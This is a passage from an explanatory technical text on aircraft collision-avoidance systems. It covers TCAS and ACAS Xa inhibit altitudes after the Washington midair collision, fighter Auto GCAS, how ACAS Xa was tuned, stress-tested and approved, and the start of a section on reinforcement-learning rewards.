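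The International Civil Aviation Organization's procedures give stall, wind-shear and ground-proximity warnings precedence over resolution advisories. A rough calculation supports putting ground warnings ahead of resolution advisories. Suppose obeying a ground warning always caused an NMAC, and ignoring a genuine one always caused a crash. Since fewer than one in ten NMACs is a collision, obeying would be safer as long as the warning had at least a 10% chance of being genuine.

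### The collision over Washington

American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport at night while an Army Black Hawk flew south along the Potomac on a published helicopter route. The helicopter crew had told the controller they could see the jet, and the controller had approved visual separation, which made the crew responsible for keeping clear of the jet by eye. The two aircraft collided, and all 67 people on board them died.

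The NTSB's report gives this sequence:

| Seconds before collision | Jet's height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 500 ft | Automatic height callout in the jet |
| 26 | – | Conflict alert begins on the controller's display |
| 20 | 448 ft | TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" in the jet |
| 15 | – | Helicopter crew again reports the traffic in sight |
| 6 | 341 ft | Jet levels its wings on final approach |
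| 0 | About 278 ft | Collision |

The announcement at 20 seconds was a traffic alert, which prompts pilots to look for another aircraft but doesn't tell them to manoeuvre. At a greater height, TCAS would have followed it with a resolution advisory as the danger grew, but the jet was already about 450 ft below the height at which those advisories stop. The NTSB found that TCAS worked as designed but was ineffective because of its alerting criteria and inhibit heights (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

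The traffic alert was little help by itself. The airline had trained its crews not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone, and the spoken alert gave no direction to look in. The pilots were also busy turning close to the runway. They appear to have seen the helicopter about one second before impact.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first listed the Federal Aviation Administration's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, the agency's failure to act on earlier recommendations, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. The inhibit was not the main cause of the accident, but collision avoidance is supposed to work when the other layers of protection have failed, and here it could not advise a manoeuvre.

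### What an advisory could have done

The pilot model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much height a climb advisory could have gained the jet. The jet lost about 170 ft in its last 20 seconds, or 8.5 ft/s. If it had received a climb advisory 15 seconds before the collision, and the pilots had responded as the model assumes, it would have ended up about 265 ft above the point where it hit the helicopter. With an advisory at 10 seconds, the gain would have been just under 100 ft, which is about the vertical limit for an NMAC.

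The NTSB ran more detailed simulations of the same encounter. If the jet had carried ACAS Xa, its crew would have received the traffic alert about eight seconds earlier but still no resolution advisory, because the inhibit heights are the same. When the investigators changed the ACAS Xa logic to allow advisories down to 300 ft, the risk of an NMAC fell by more than 90% (Wagner, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). In another simulation, equipping the helicopter with a development version of ACAS Xr, the variant for rotorcraft, reduced the risk by more than half without any change to the jet's inhibits.

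These effects are large, but they come from a single encounter that investigators studied because it ended in a collision, so an advisory was almost certainly needed. The simulations therefore show the benefit of a lower inhibit altitude but not its main drawback, the extra advisories in the many encounters that would have ended safely.

### What the inhibits assume about risk

The inhibit on descend advisories is easy to justify. An aircraft at 800 ft descending at 1,500 ft/min will hit the ground in 32 seconds if it keeps descending, whereas the intruder may miss it. Withholding the advisory is sensible unless a collision is very likely and cannot be avoided any other way.

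Inhibiting all advisories needs a different justification, because it also withholds climb advisories, which would take the aircraft away from the ground. It makes sense only if low-altitude advisories do more harm overall, through false alarms and disrupted landings, than the collisions they would prevent.

That may have been true when engineers chose the heights. According to the NTSB, early versions of the system issued advisories to landing aircraft because of aircraft waiting on the ground to take off. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so the system can filter out many of these alerts, but nobody lowered the inhibit heights.

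There are still good reasons to be cautious about lowering the inhibits. Aircraft using visual separation often pass close together without danger, and TCAS can't detect whether the pilots have each other in sight. Near Washington, airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 ft vertically about 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024. TCAS issued about 15 resolution advisories a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport over a partly overlapping period. If lower inhibits turned even one in 20 of those close passes into a new advisory, the monthly total would more than double. Many of the new advisories would make an aircraft abandon its landing and climb into busy airspace.

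Real accidents are very rare. A rule that interrupts thousands of safe landings to prevent one collision might still be worth having, since a collision can kill everyone on board two aircraft. But the interruptions also carry some risk, and crews who see too many false alarms may respond more slowly to a real one. The NTSB's case for change depends on ACAS Xa being better than TCAS at distinguishing real collision threats from false alarms.

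A designer could also replace the inhibit on climbs with a finite penalty. With the other 2011 ACAS X penalties unchanged, raising the penalty for an advisory at low altitude from 0.01 to 0.2 would allow one only if it cut the probability of an NMAC by more than about 20 percentage points. This would suppress most advisories about aircraft that are likely to pass safely, but still allow one in an encounter as dangerous as the one over Washington.

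### Waiting just above the threshold

The ACAS X table's value for waiting assumes that an advisory will still be available later. This assumption is wrong when an aircraft is about to descend through the fixed 900 ft threshold, because the advisory won't be available below it.

In the three-step example from the previous section, the system waited when the intruder was level with 30 seconds left, because waiting had a cost of 0.042 and an immediate advisory 0.074. Suppose the ownship will cross the inhibit height within the next 10 seconds, and that an advisory already in force stays in force. Waiting now means never alerting, and the probability of an NMAC is then:

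0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.20

An immediate advisory is now much the better choice, but a table that doesn't include height above the ground would still favour waiting.

An advisory can also disappear after it has started. *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, a NASA study (Rorie and Sadler, 2026), describes an approach in which the crew receives a climb advisory at 950 ft and loses it at 900 ft. At 760 ft/min, the descent rate in another of the study's scenarios, an aircraft descends those 50 ft in about four seconds. The pilot model assumes a five-second delay, so the advisory could disappear before the pilots act on it. Some pilots in the study said losing an advisory this way would suggest the danger had passed. They recommended keeping an advisory active once it has started.

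### Where a new threshold might go

After the collision, RTCA, which writes US technical standards for aviation equipment, set up a team to consider lower inhibit altitudes for ACAS Xa. Rorie and Sadler tested one proposal with 12 airline and business-jet pilots. The proposal would allow advisories down to 500 ft on approach, instead of 900 ft, and from 400 ft on departure, instead of 1,100 ft. Their scenarios keep the current inhibit on descend advisories, so the change would mostly restore advisories to climb or level off.

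All 12 pilots wanted lower inhibits, provided that the change didn't greatly increase unnecessary alerts. They also said they would have followed every advisory in the scenarios. They rated workload on approach 7% to 8% higher with the proposed heights, but didn't consider this a serious objection when the threat was real. They warned that it would be "a disaster" if crews lost confidence in the system.

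The study is weak evidence on the most important question because none of its scenarios included an unnecessary alert, the researchers presented it as a response to the Washington collision, and the pilots looked at storyboards instead of flying a simulator. Rorie and Sadler acknowledge these limitations, and the pilots asked for further work on alert rates.

The proposed 500 ft threshold would also probably not have produced an advisory in the Washington collision. The jet descended through 500 ft about 30 seconds before the impact. Even ACAS Xa would have given its first traffic alert only about 28 seconds before the impact, and a resolution advisory normally comes later. The NTSB's simulation worked because it allowed advisories down to 300 ft. Of the 11 pilots who suggested a height for approaches, seven chose 500 ft and one chose 800 ft. Only the other three chose a height low enough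 to have made a difference, with two choosing 300 ft and one choosing the ground.

A threshold of 500 ft could still prevent other collisions. Several pilots thought that abandoning a landing below 200 ft would add substantially to their workload, which is a reason not to set the threshold much lower. The choice should depend on how often close encounters and false alerts occur at each height, which simulation can estimate far better than a discussion among pilots.

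### What has changed since the accident

The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration study lower inhibit altitudes for ACAS Xa and, if they prove safe, require airlines to adopt them. It also recommended ACAS X for all aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and ACAS Xr for all rotorcraft in the airspace around the busiest airports. At the time of the NTSB's report, no airline was using ACAS Xa, and no ACAS Xa equipment was available for the type of jet in the accident.

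The agency also asked for wider use of ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions about once a second. Most aircraft in controlled airspace must already transmit these broadcasts (ADS-B Out), but they don't have to carry equipment to receive them (ADS-B In). In a simulation of the accident, an alerting system based on ADS-B In gave the jet's crew a first warning, with the helicopter's direction and distance, 59 seconds before the collision. This kind of alert doesn't command a manoeuvre, so it can help at low altitude without sending an aircraft towards the ground.

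Congress took almost two years to agree on a response. The House of Representatives passed the ALERT Act in April 2026. It would require a study of lower inhibit altitudes. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) lists false alerts, effects on crews during critical phases of flight and the NTSB's simulations among the factors to consider. The NTSB objected that this did not fully implement its recommendations.

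Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, reports that negotiators from both chambers announced a combined bill on 7 December 2026, which neither chamber had yet passed. The bill would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out. It would also direct the Federal Aviation Administration to plan for the adoption of ACAS X and better protection at low altitude.

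The Federal Aviation Administration has meanwhile changed the earlier layers of protection. It removed the section of helicopter route where the collision happened. In November 2026 it also made permanent its restrictions on visual separation involving helicopters near many busier airports, according to *FAA Makes Helicopter Separation Ban Permanent* (Walsh, 2026). These changes reduce the number of encounters that would need a low-altitude advisory, without increasing false alarms.

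### Helicopters and small drones

Helicopters and drones can't use the altitude inhibits used on airliners, because they may spend a whole flight below 1,000 ft. US rules keep most small drones below 400 ft, where a system with the TCAS thresholds would never give an advisory.

The versions of ACAS X for these aircraft therefore use different manoeuvres. Katz and colleagues explain that ACAS sXu, for small drones, and ACAS Xr select from a smaller set of vertical advisories with lower climb and descent rates, and also use horizontal ones. Close to the ground, a level turn is more useful than a descent because it loses no height, but it can still take the aircraft towards a building or a hillside.

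The NTSB lists a draft cutoff of 100 or 200 ft for ACAS Xr, below which the system would stop alerting. The Black Hawk's radio altimeter read between 266 and 281 ft in the last 15 seconds before the collision, so the system would have stayed active with either cutoff. This is consistent with the simulated reduction in risk.

A cutoff that low protects less against hitting the ground than the airliner's inhibits do. From 250 ft, a descent at only 500 ft/min reaches the surface in 30 seconds. The cutoff also depends only on height, so it can't prevent a turn towards a tower beside the helicopter. A designer has to handle such obstacles separately, for example by discarding turns that cross a mapped obstacle or by confining the aircraft to airspace already checked for obstacles, as Amazon's delivery drones do with their tube.

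RTCA published the standard for ACAS sXu in 2022. The standard for ACAS Xr, which covers crewed and uncrewed rotorcraft and other aircraft that take off vertically, has taken longer. EUROCAE opened the European draft for comment in March 2026 (*Open Consultation for ED-354*, 2026). RTCA planned to finish the standard in August 2026, according to its meeting minutes (RTCA, 2025), but in June its list of documents in preparation still showed a placeholder instead of a document number (RTCA, 2026).

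Flight testing of ACAS Xr has begun. A contractor's report published by the FAA describes three series of flights, each with planned encounters and a flight near a busy airport to test how well the system tracks traffic. The contractor completed all three series and reported its findings, including some anomalies, to the committees that write the standards.

### Automatic ground recovery in fighters

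Fighter pilots fly low on purpose and sometimes dive towards the ground, so a minimum altitude would either restrict their flying or offer little protection. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed, intervenes based on the time left to recover. It has been in service on the F-16 since 2014 and on the F-35 since 2019.

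The system stores a digital map of the terrain and repeatedly predicts where the aircraft would go if it began a recovery now. On the F-16, the recovery is a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at about 5 g. As long as the predicted path clears the terrain by a set margin, the system does not intervene. When the margin is nearly gone, it takes control, flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

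A simplified calculation shows why this works better than a fixed height. Consider a fighter at 250 m/s, or about 490 knots, over flat ground. In a 5 g pull-up, roughly 4 g is available to bend the path upwards, which gives a turn radius of:

r = v² / 4g = 250² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,590 m

An aircraft diving at an angle θ loses r(1 − cos θ) in height before it levels out, which is about 210 m in a 30° dive and 800 m in a 60° dive. A hard deck at 500 m would interrupt the 30° dive well before it became dangerous, but would come too late to save the aircraft in the 60° dive. It would also forbid level flight at 100 m, which needs no recovery. The real system must allow for the roll and the time to build up g, so it starts the recovery earlier than these figures suggest.

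Auto GCAS compares the predicted recovery path with the ground, and the result does not depend on whether the pilot is chasing a target or flying home. In FastMDP, by contrast, a valuable enough goal can justify flying closer to the terrain.

The developers ranked their requirements:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions.

Avoiding collisions comes last among the requirements for Auto GCAS. The first requirement is that the system must not create a new danger, for example by pulling up hard because of a faulty reading. The second is that it must not interfere with legitimate low flying. If it kept taking over when the pilot was about to recover anyway, pilots would switch it off, and it would then prevent no crashes. The airliner inhibits also limit unnecessary alerts, but they do so by removing protection below a fixed height, whereas Auto GCAS stays active near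 the ground and delays its action until very little time remains.

The system can delay because it flies the aircraft itself and doesn't have to allow for a pilot's reaction time. An advisory has to come earlier, and many situations that look dangerous five seconds ahead would have resolved themselves. Automatic recovery also works when the pilot is unconscious, a particular risk in fighters because hard turns drain blood from the brain. In 2016, a student pilot passed out during a training flight over Arizona, and Auto GCAS pulled the F-16 out of its dive.

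By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving more than ten F-16 pilots. Each case depends on judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, though there is little doubt of that when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive. The count doesn't show how often the system fails, and the system can avoid only the terrain on its map.

### When the ground and another fighter conflict

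The US Air Force has also flight-tested automatic air collision avoidance on F-16s. The aircraft exchange their possible escape manoeuvres by data link and choose a combination that keeps them apart. Combining this system with Auto GCAS creates a new problem, because the best escape from another aircraft may lead into the ground.

Suppose three escapes are available:

| Escape | Closest distance to the other aircraft | Lowest height above terrain |
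|---|---|---|
| Dive left | 200 m | −30 m |
| Level turn right | 120 m | 60 m |
| Climb right | 70 m | 300 m |

A negative height means that the path hits the ground. If a designer simply added points for distance from the other aircraft and from the terrain, a high enough weight on traffic would make the system choose the dive. Under the ranked requirements, the system must do no harm, so it should first discard any escape that hits the terrain, then choose the remaining one with the greatest separation, which here is the level turn.

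This method doesn't cover the case where every escape from the other aircraft leads into the ground, so the system needs a fallback. As on an airliner, the argument for putting terrain first is that flying into the ground is a certain crash, while the other aircraft may still miss or move out of the way. Two fighters can also avoid each other by coordinating their escapes.

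## How ACAS Xa was tuned, tested and approved

The penalties in the 2011 ACAS X table were preliminary. The engineers had set the penalty for an alert at a hundredth of the penalty for an NMAC before they knew how the system would behave in real traffic. They then changed the penalties repeatedly, tested each new table in simulation, flight-tested the system and got it approved by the standards bodies. The standard for airliners was finished in 2018.

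### Fifteen months of tuning

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes a tuning cycle that engineers completed nine times in 15 months. They calculated a table from the current penalties, then ran ACAS X and TCAS through identical simulated encounters. They compared the risk ratios, the number of alerts, and two kinds of advisory that pilots distrust: reversals, and crossings through the intruder's altitude. ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. Where it fell short, the engineers changed the penalties that seemed responsible, or added a new one, and started again.

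All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS, but pilots would have struggled to trust the first one. In one encounter, it reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict.

| Measure, compared with TCAS | Early versions | Ninth version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | Lower | 59% lower |
| All alerts | Fewer | 59% fewer |
| Climb and descend advisories | More | 28% fewer |
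| Reversals | Nearly 5 times as many | 65% fewer |
| Altitude crossings | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Strengthened advisories | – | 6% more |

To stop the repeated reversals, the engineers raised the penalty for the first reversal and made the penalty for any later one infinite, which set a hard limit of one reversal.

The developers added a term to the cost function to reduce the excess of climbs and descents. The term grows with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical rate and the rate the advisory requires, so telling a climbing pilot to level off is penalized less than telling the pilot to descend. As a side effect, ACAS X now tends to start with the mildest advisory that should work and strengthen it if the intruder comes closer. This explains the last row of the table, which shows the only target that ACAS X missed.

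Most of the reduction in alerts came from ordinary traffic. More than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal operations, and about half involve aircraft deliberately passing 500 ft apart vertically under visual separation. When two level aircraft approach head-on with that separation, TCAS always alerts and the tuned ACAS X does not.

### Predicting results and learning preferences

Each cycle requires a new table and a new set of simulations. A surrogate model saves some of this work by predicting the results for untested weights. It is a formula fitted to the results for weights that engineers have already tried.

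Suppose alert penalties of 0.01 and 0.04 produced 600 and 400 alerts. If the number of alerts falls by the same amount each time the penalty doubles, a penalty of 0.02 should produce 500. If the engineers then simulate that penalty and find 470 alerts, they refit the formula. Tuning many penalties at once requires a more complicated formula, but the procedure is the same. Predictions are least reliable far from the penalties already tried, so a promising set still needs a full simulation before it is adopted.

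*Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) applied the method to aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways, where TCAS alerts so frequently that pilots often switch off its resolution advisories during the approach.

A surrogate can predict how many NMACs and alerts a set of weights will produce, but people have to decide which combination they prefer. They can't decide on safety alone, because a perfectly safe system could alert all the time, as a developer named Castle points out in a quote published by the Flight Safety Foundation. Regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations may also disagree about how many extra alerts are worth accepting.

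Few people could state an exact exchange rate between alerts and NMACs, but most could choose between two results. Preference elicitation infers the rate from such choices. Suppose design A has 10 NMACs and 60,000 alerts per million encounters, and design B has 14 and 40,000. Someone who prefers A accepts 20,000 extra alerts to avoid four NMACs, so they must weight one NMAC at least as heavily as 5,000 alerts. If they also prefer a design with 12 NMACs and 40,000 alerts to design A, they must weight one NMAC less heavily than 10,000 alerts. Further questions would narrow the range. Since people's answers are sometimes inconsistent, a Bayesian version treats each answer as evidence instead of a strict bound.

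The exchange rate found this way doesn't have to match the one in the table. The table uses a much simpler model of traffic than the simulations do, so engineers can treat the table's penalties as settings to adjust until the simulated results have the balance people want.

### Encounter models and the risk ratio

All these comparisons depend on simulated traffic from an encounter model. The main US model for aircraft in contact with air traffic control uses nine months of radar data from 2007 and 2008, covering 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters.

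The model consists of two Bayesian networks, which represent how variables depend on each other. The first generates the starting conditions of an encounter and reflects, for example, that aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster. The second generates changes in speed, turn rate and vertical rate as the encounter continues. This model is "correlated", meaning it generates the two flight paths together, because a controller's instructions may affect both. Uncorrelated models generate each path separately and represent aircraft flying visually without a controller's help. Katz and colleagues note that models of new aircraft types, such as air taxis, have to rely on expert judgement because these aircraft have little or no radar history.

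Engineers estimate the risk ratio by simulating encounters with and without the system. Suppose 100,000 encounters without the system produce 300 NMACs, and another 100,000 with it produce 12. The risk ratio is 12/300, or 4%.

The uncertainty comes mostly from the smaller count. For rare events, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately:

√(1/12 + 1/300) ≈ 0.29

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way on the logarithmic scale, which here means dividing and multiplying the risk ratio by about 1.8. The resulting range, 2.2% to 7.1%, is too wide for tuning, where one version may be only 10% or 20% better than another. Narrowing the interval to about 10% either way would take about 440 NMACs with the system, and therefore about 3.7 million encounters in each set.

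### Importance sampling

Most of those encounters would contribute nothing, because the aircraft would never come close. Importance sampling generates dangerous encounters more often than the model does, and corrects for this by giving each one a smaller weight.

Suppose 2% of the model's encounters put the aircraft on dangerously close paths, and the system fails in 0.6% of those. An ordinary sample of 100,000 contains 2,000 close encounters and produces about 12 NMACs, as before. If engineers instead make 95% of the sample close encounters, it should produce about 570 NMACs. Each NMAC gets a weight of 0.02/0.95, or about 0.021, so the weighted total is again about 12. The estimated NMAC probability is the same on average, but its 95% margin of error falls from about 57% of the estimate to about 8%.

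The method can go wrong if the engineers misjudge which encounters are dangerous. The other 5% of the sample represents 98% of the model's traffic, so each of those encounters has a weight of 19.6. A single unexpected NMAC among them would add more to the total than the other 570 NMACs combined. If the sample contained no such NMAC, the estimate would look precise but could be far too low.

In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) reduced this danger by first running a million ordinary encounters to see which ones TCAS failed to resolve. They then designed a sample in which 95% of encounters had a planned horizontal miss distance of less than about 500 ft, and almost half had a planned vertical miss distance below 100 ft. Ordinary sampling and importance sampling both gave an NMAC probability of about 0.003 per encounter without TCAS, but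 importance sampling needed far fewer encounters to converge on that value.

### Published results for TCAS and ACAS Xa

Espindle and colleagues estimated that TCAS cuts risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft is equipped and about 62 when both are. The table compares their risk ratios with those from an earlier study, which tested almost the same TCAS logic in a European encounter model.

| Equipment and response | US model | European model |
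|---|---|---|
| One aircraft has TCAS | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| Both have TCAS and both pilots respond | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Both have TCAS but one pilot ignores it | 9.6% | 20.2% |

In the European model, equipping one aircraft cuts the risk by a factor of only about 4.5. This is partly because more aircraft climb or descend in the European encounters, and TCAS tracks an intruder's altitude less accurately when its vertical rate is changing. In the US model, the risk ratio was 10.8% against level intruders and 16.1% against non-level intruders.

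Airspace with a lower risk ratio can still have more NMACs. The US model has a lower risk ratio than the European one, but encounters were about seven times as frequent per flight hour in the US data. Multiplying the encounter rate, the NMAC probability and the risk ratio gives about four times as many NMACs per flight hour in the US model as in the European one.

The last row of the table includes NMACs that TCAS causes. Espindle and colleagues separate unresolved NMACs, which happen with or without the system, from induced ones, which happen only with it. Induced NMACs add 0.3 percentage points to the risk ratio when both pilots respond and 4.3 points when one ignores the advisory, because the other aircraft may then manoeuvre into the path of the one that did not move as expected.

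For ACAS X, Holland and colleagues reported a risk ratio of 1.48% in 2013, against 3.60% for TCAS. The advantage was smaller in later tests. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces Federal Aviation Administration results for a later version, ACAS Xa 0.10.3. Near mid-air collisions were 17% and 20% less likely with this version than with TCAS in two sets containing millions of encounters. They were 54% less likely in a set built around a known TCAS weakness, a failure to reverse a bad advisory in time. In recorded traffic, ACAS Xa alerted 52% less often than TCAS.

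The smaller safety gain doesn't prove the first estimate was wrong, because the logic changed between 2013 and 2018 and the test conditions may have too. The later figures are the better guide to the system that RTCA accepted. On this evidence, ACAS Xa moderately improves safety and greatly reduces the number of alerts.

### Searching for the likeliest failures

Adaptive stress testing is used to find out how the remaining NMACs happen, which a risk ratio doesn't show. It searches for individual failures, starting with the most likely. It treats the search as an MDP in which a program tries to make the collision-avoidance system fail.

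At each step, the program picks a seed for the simulator's random-number generator, which determines chance events such as small changes in the aircraft's motion. It receives a large reward if the encounter ends in an NMAC. Otherwise it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, which steers the search towards closer passes. The program also adds the logarithm of each step's probability to its score, so the search favours failures that don't need many unlikely events.

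For example, three events that each have a probability of 0.1 together add ln 0.001, or −6.9, to the score. One event with a probability of 0.01 and two with a probability of 0.5 together add ln 0.0025, or −6.0. If both sequences lead to an NMAC, the second scores higher because it is more likely.

The search uses Monte Carlo tree search and needs no access to the inner workings of ACAS X. A differential version runs ACAS X and TCAS side by side. It rewards an NMAC with ACAS X and penalises one with TCAS, which steers the search towards encounters where only ACAS X fails. Engineers need to find such cases even if ACAS X is safer on average.

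Lee and colleagues used both versions to find and analyse rare encounters in which ACAS X prototypes could still allow an NMAC. Their simulated sensors had no noise, so measurement noise could not have caused these failures. They report that understanding the remaining risk helped with development and certification. Some risk will always remain, because pilots take time to respond and a system that alerted early enough for every possible manoeuvre would alert far too often.

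Stress testing doesn't measure how often failures occur, and a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist. Stress-test results are most useful alongside a risk ratio, which provides the frequency.

### What the flight tests changed

Simulations can misrepresent the sensors, the aircraft or the pilots, so the developers also flew ACAS Xa. The first flight tests used scripted encounters in controlled airspace. For the August 2013 flights, Holland and colleagues planned 12 types of encounter, along with tests of coordination with TCAS and tests with several intruders at once.

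Two major series of developmental flights included 279 scripted encounters in total. According to Katz and colleagues, engineers used the results to correct and validate their simulation tools. Pilots also commented on the alerts, and the flights revealed several performance problems for the developers to address.

These flights could not measure the risk ratio. Even if they had been a random sample of real encounters, 279 without an NMAC would only show that the probability of an NMAC was below about 1%, and the baseline in the US model is lower than that, at 0.3%. The test pilots also had to keep a safe distance throughout. The flights' main use in the safety case was therefore to check the simulations that produced the risk estimates.

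The operational evaluation then tested ACAS Xa in unscripted traffic across the United States for nine months. It led to changes to the traffic alert logic and adjustments to the software that tracks intruders. A similar trial of TCAS in the 1980s had led engineers to raise the height below which it stops alerting.

### From a standard to an aircraft

On 20 September 2018, RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publish matching performance standards after regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers have reviewed the design and its test results.

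The ACAS Xa standard provides manufacturers with 362 algorithms as computer code and about 80 MB of data, including the logic tables. Stroeve reports in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that the standard doesn't include the MDP or the cost function used to compute those tables. An outside engineer can therefore test the finished logic but can't use the standard to recalculate it with different weights.

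A standard doesn't authorise anyone to install the equipment. The remaining steps are:

1. The Federal Aviation Administration issues a technical standard order, which is TSO-C219 for ACAS Xa, and the European regulator issues its own equivalent.
2. A manufacturer builds a unit and shows that it complies.
3. The regulator approves the installation on a particular type of aircraft.
4. Airlines and air traffic controllers adopt the approved procedures and training.

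After that, researchers continue to look for problems using the reports that TCAS and ACAS X broadcast whenever they issue a resolution advisory. The standard can also change. EUROCONTROL's *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (2022), intended for use by the European regulator, tested a proposed change in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours.

Adoption has been slow. TCAS was still the mandated system when Katz and colleagues wrote in October 2025. Airlines had not started using ACAS Xa when the NTSB reported on the Washington collision, more than seven years after RTCA accepted the system. Aircraft with TCAS and aircraft with ACAS Xa will fly in the same airspace for years, so ACAS Xa coordinates advisories the same way TCAS does.

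### The same models for tuning and testing

Engineers kept changing ACAS X until it did well in simulation, then used similar simulations to show that it was safe. If both sets of simulations share a mistake, the system may do well because of that mistake, and the final test may not reveal it. Stroeve, a researcher at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), argues that regulators need tests that are independent enough of the ones the designers used.

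The main example is altimeter errors, which validation studies have typically left out of the simulated encounter and then added at random to the final vertical distance. In a real encounter, the error is present from the start and can change the advisory. In one of Stroeve's simulations without sensor errors, ACAS Xa first told a descending pilot to keep descending, then reversed to a climb, and the aircraft passed 1,376 ft apart. With sensor errors, it sometimes told the pilot to descend faster instead, which led to an NMAC.

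NLR's simulations use an agent-based model, which represents each pilot, sensor and aircraft separately and lets their errors affect each other. Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues describe the model, which is part of a simulator that NLR and a software company built for EUROCONTROL. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) compares the usual shortcut with simulations that include altimeter errors throughout, using four sets of 50,000 encounters. The table gives the increase in the estimated NMAC probability.

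| Aircraft movements | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes of vertical rate | 8.0% | 20% |
| Turns and changes of vertical rate | 5.8% | 10% |

The shortcut underestimated the risk for both systems, and by a larger percentage for ACAS Xa. Stroeve suggests that tuning ACAS Xa with the shortcut may have made it less robust. The percentages alone don't establish this, because ACAS Xa started from a considerably lower risk in these encounters. If the original estimates were 10 NMACs per thousand encounters for TCAS and 1 for ACAS Xa, increases of 5.6% and 63% would add nearly equal amounts, 0.56 and 0.63. The encounters with changes of vertical rate provide stronger support, because sensor errors in them contributed more to the total NMAC probability for ACAS Xa than for TCAS.

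Pilot behaviour affected the results more than sensor errors or the choice of system did. In one simulated encounter, ACAS Xa kept the aircraft 450 ft apart when one pilot ignored it, but an NMAC occurred when that pilot responded late. The late manoeuvre began just as the system was reversing its advice. A model in which pilots either respond on time or not at all would not reproduce this failure.

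In a Delft University of Technology thesis, *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, van Beek (2021) ran each randomised encounter 10,000 times and reached similar conclusions. ACAS Xa generally had fewer NMACs than TCAS but was more sensitive to pilot behaviour and altimeter errors. For example, doubling the average response delay roughly doubled its NMAC probability. The thesis was a collaboration with NLR and used the same simulator, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. Both studies used encounters chosen to be dangerous and didn't weight them by how often they occur, so neither measures the risk in real airspace.

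The developers partly answer the criticism in their own papers. Holland and colleagues drew evidence from the US encounter model, a separate European model, more than 100,000 recorded TCAS encounters and a flight simulator, and they examined hundreds of encounters individually. Katz and colleagues add that outside groups often evaluate a new system and present their results to the standards committees, and that flight tests check the simulations against real aircraft.

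Testing with different traffic data guards against tuning too closely to one set of encounters, but it doesn't reveal errors in an assumption that all the tests share. Holland and colleagues used standard models of pilot response and sensor noise throughout. According to Stroeve, even EUROCONTROL's validation used the altimeter shortcut, although it had a separate European encounter model. A more independent test would vary the pilots' responses and include sensor errors throughout each encounter, using models that the designers had not used for tuning.

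## Policies learned by reinforcement: what the reward teaches

Whenever the ACAS X engineers changed a penalty, a computer recalculated the best policy almost exactly. In reinforcement learning, a program instead flies simulated aircraft, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually changes its policy to score better. This method can handle problems far too large for a table, but nobody can be sure that the finished policy is the best one for its reward, or even close to it.

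### Learning from simulated flights

Many of these programs use Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s. An ACAS X table stores the same quantity, expressed as a penalty. The program starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them after each simulated step.

Suppose the program estimates a value of −0.10 for holding course. It holds course, receives −0.001 for the step, and reaches a state where its best estimate is −0.30. With γ at 0.99, the value calculated from this step is −0.001 + 0.99 × (−0.30), or −0.298. The program moves its estimate part of the way there, say a tenth, to about −0.12. Over millions of steps, the penalty for an NMAC lowers the value estimates in the earlier states that lead to one.

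For large problems, a neural network replaces the table and calculates an estimate for every action from the variables that describe the state. The network trained in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (Cone, Owen and colleagues, 2022) has 25 input variables. A table with only ten values for each variable would need 10²⁵ states. The network can also choose a climb and a turn together, whereas ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large drones, has separate vertical and horizontal tables because a joint one would take up terabytes.

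Correcting the network for one state also changes its estimates for others, sometimes for the worse. The program also learns only from events that occur in simulation, so if a policy has an NMAC once in 10,000 flights, another 10,000 flights will provide about one example. Cone and colleagues therefore trained their policies on encounters, about 40% of which would end in an NMAC if the ownship did nothing. They suspect this made the policies too cautious, since many alerted in every encounter.

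### What a hundred time steps are worth

The air-taxi simulator that Bertram and colleagues used to test FastMDP has a short reward function. They used it for tree search, but it could equally train a policy:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Arrival at the destination | +1 |
| NMAC (within 150 m) | −1 |
| Loss of separation (within 926 m) | −0.5 |
| Each time step | −0.001 |

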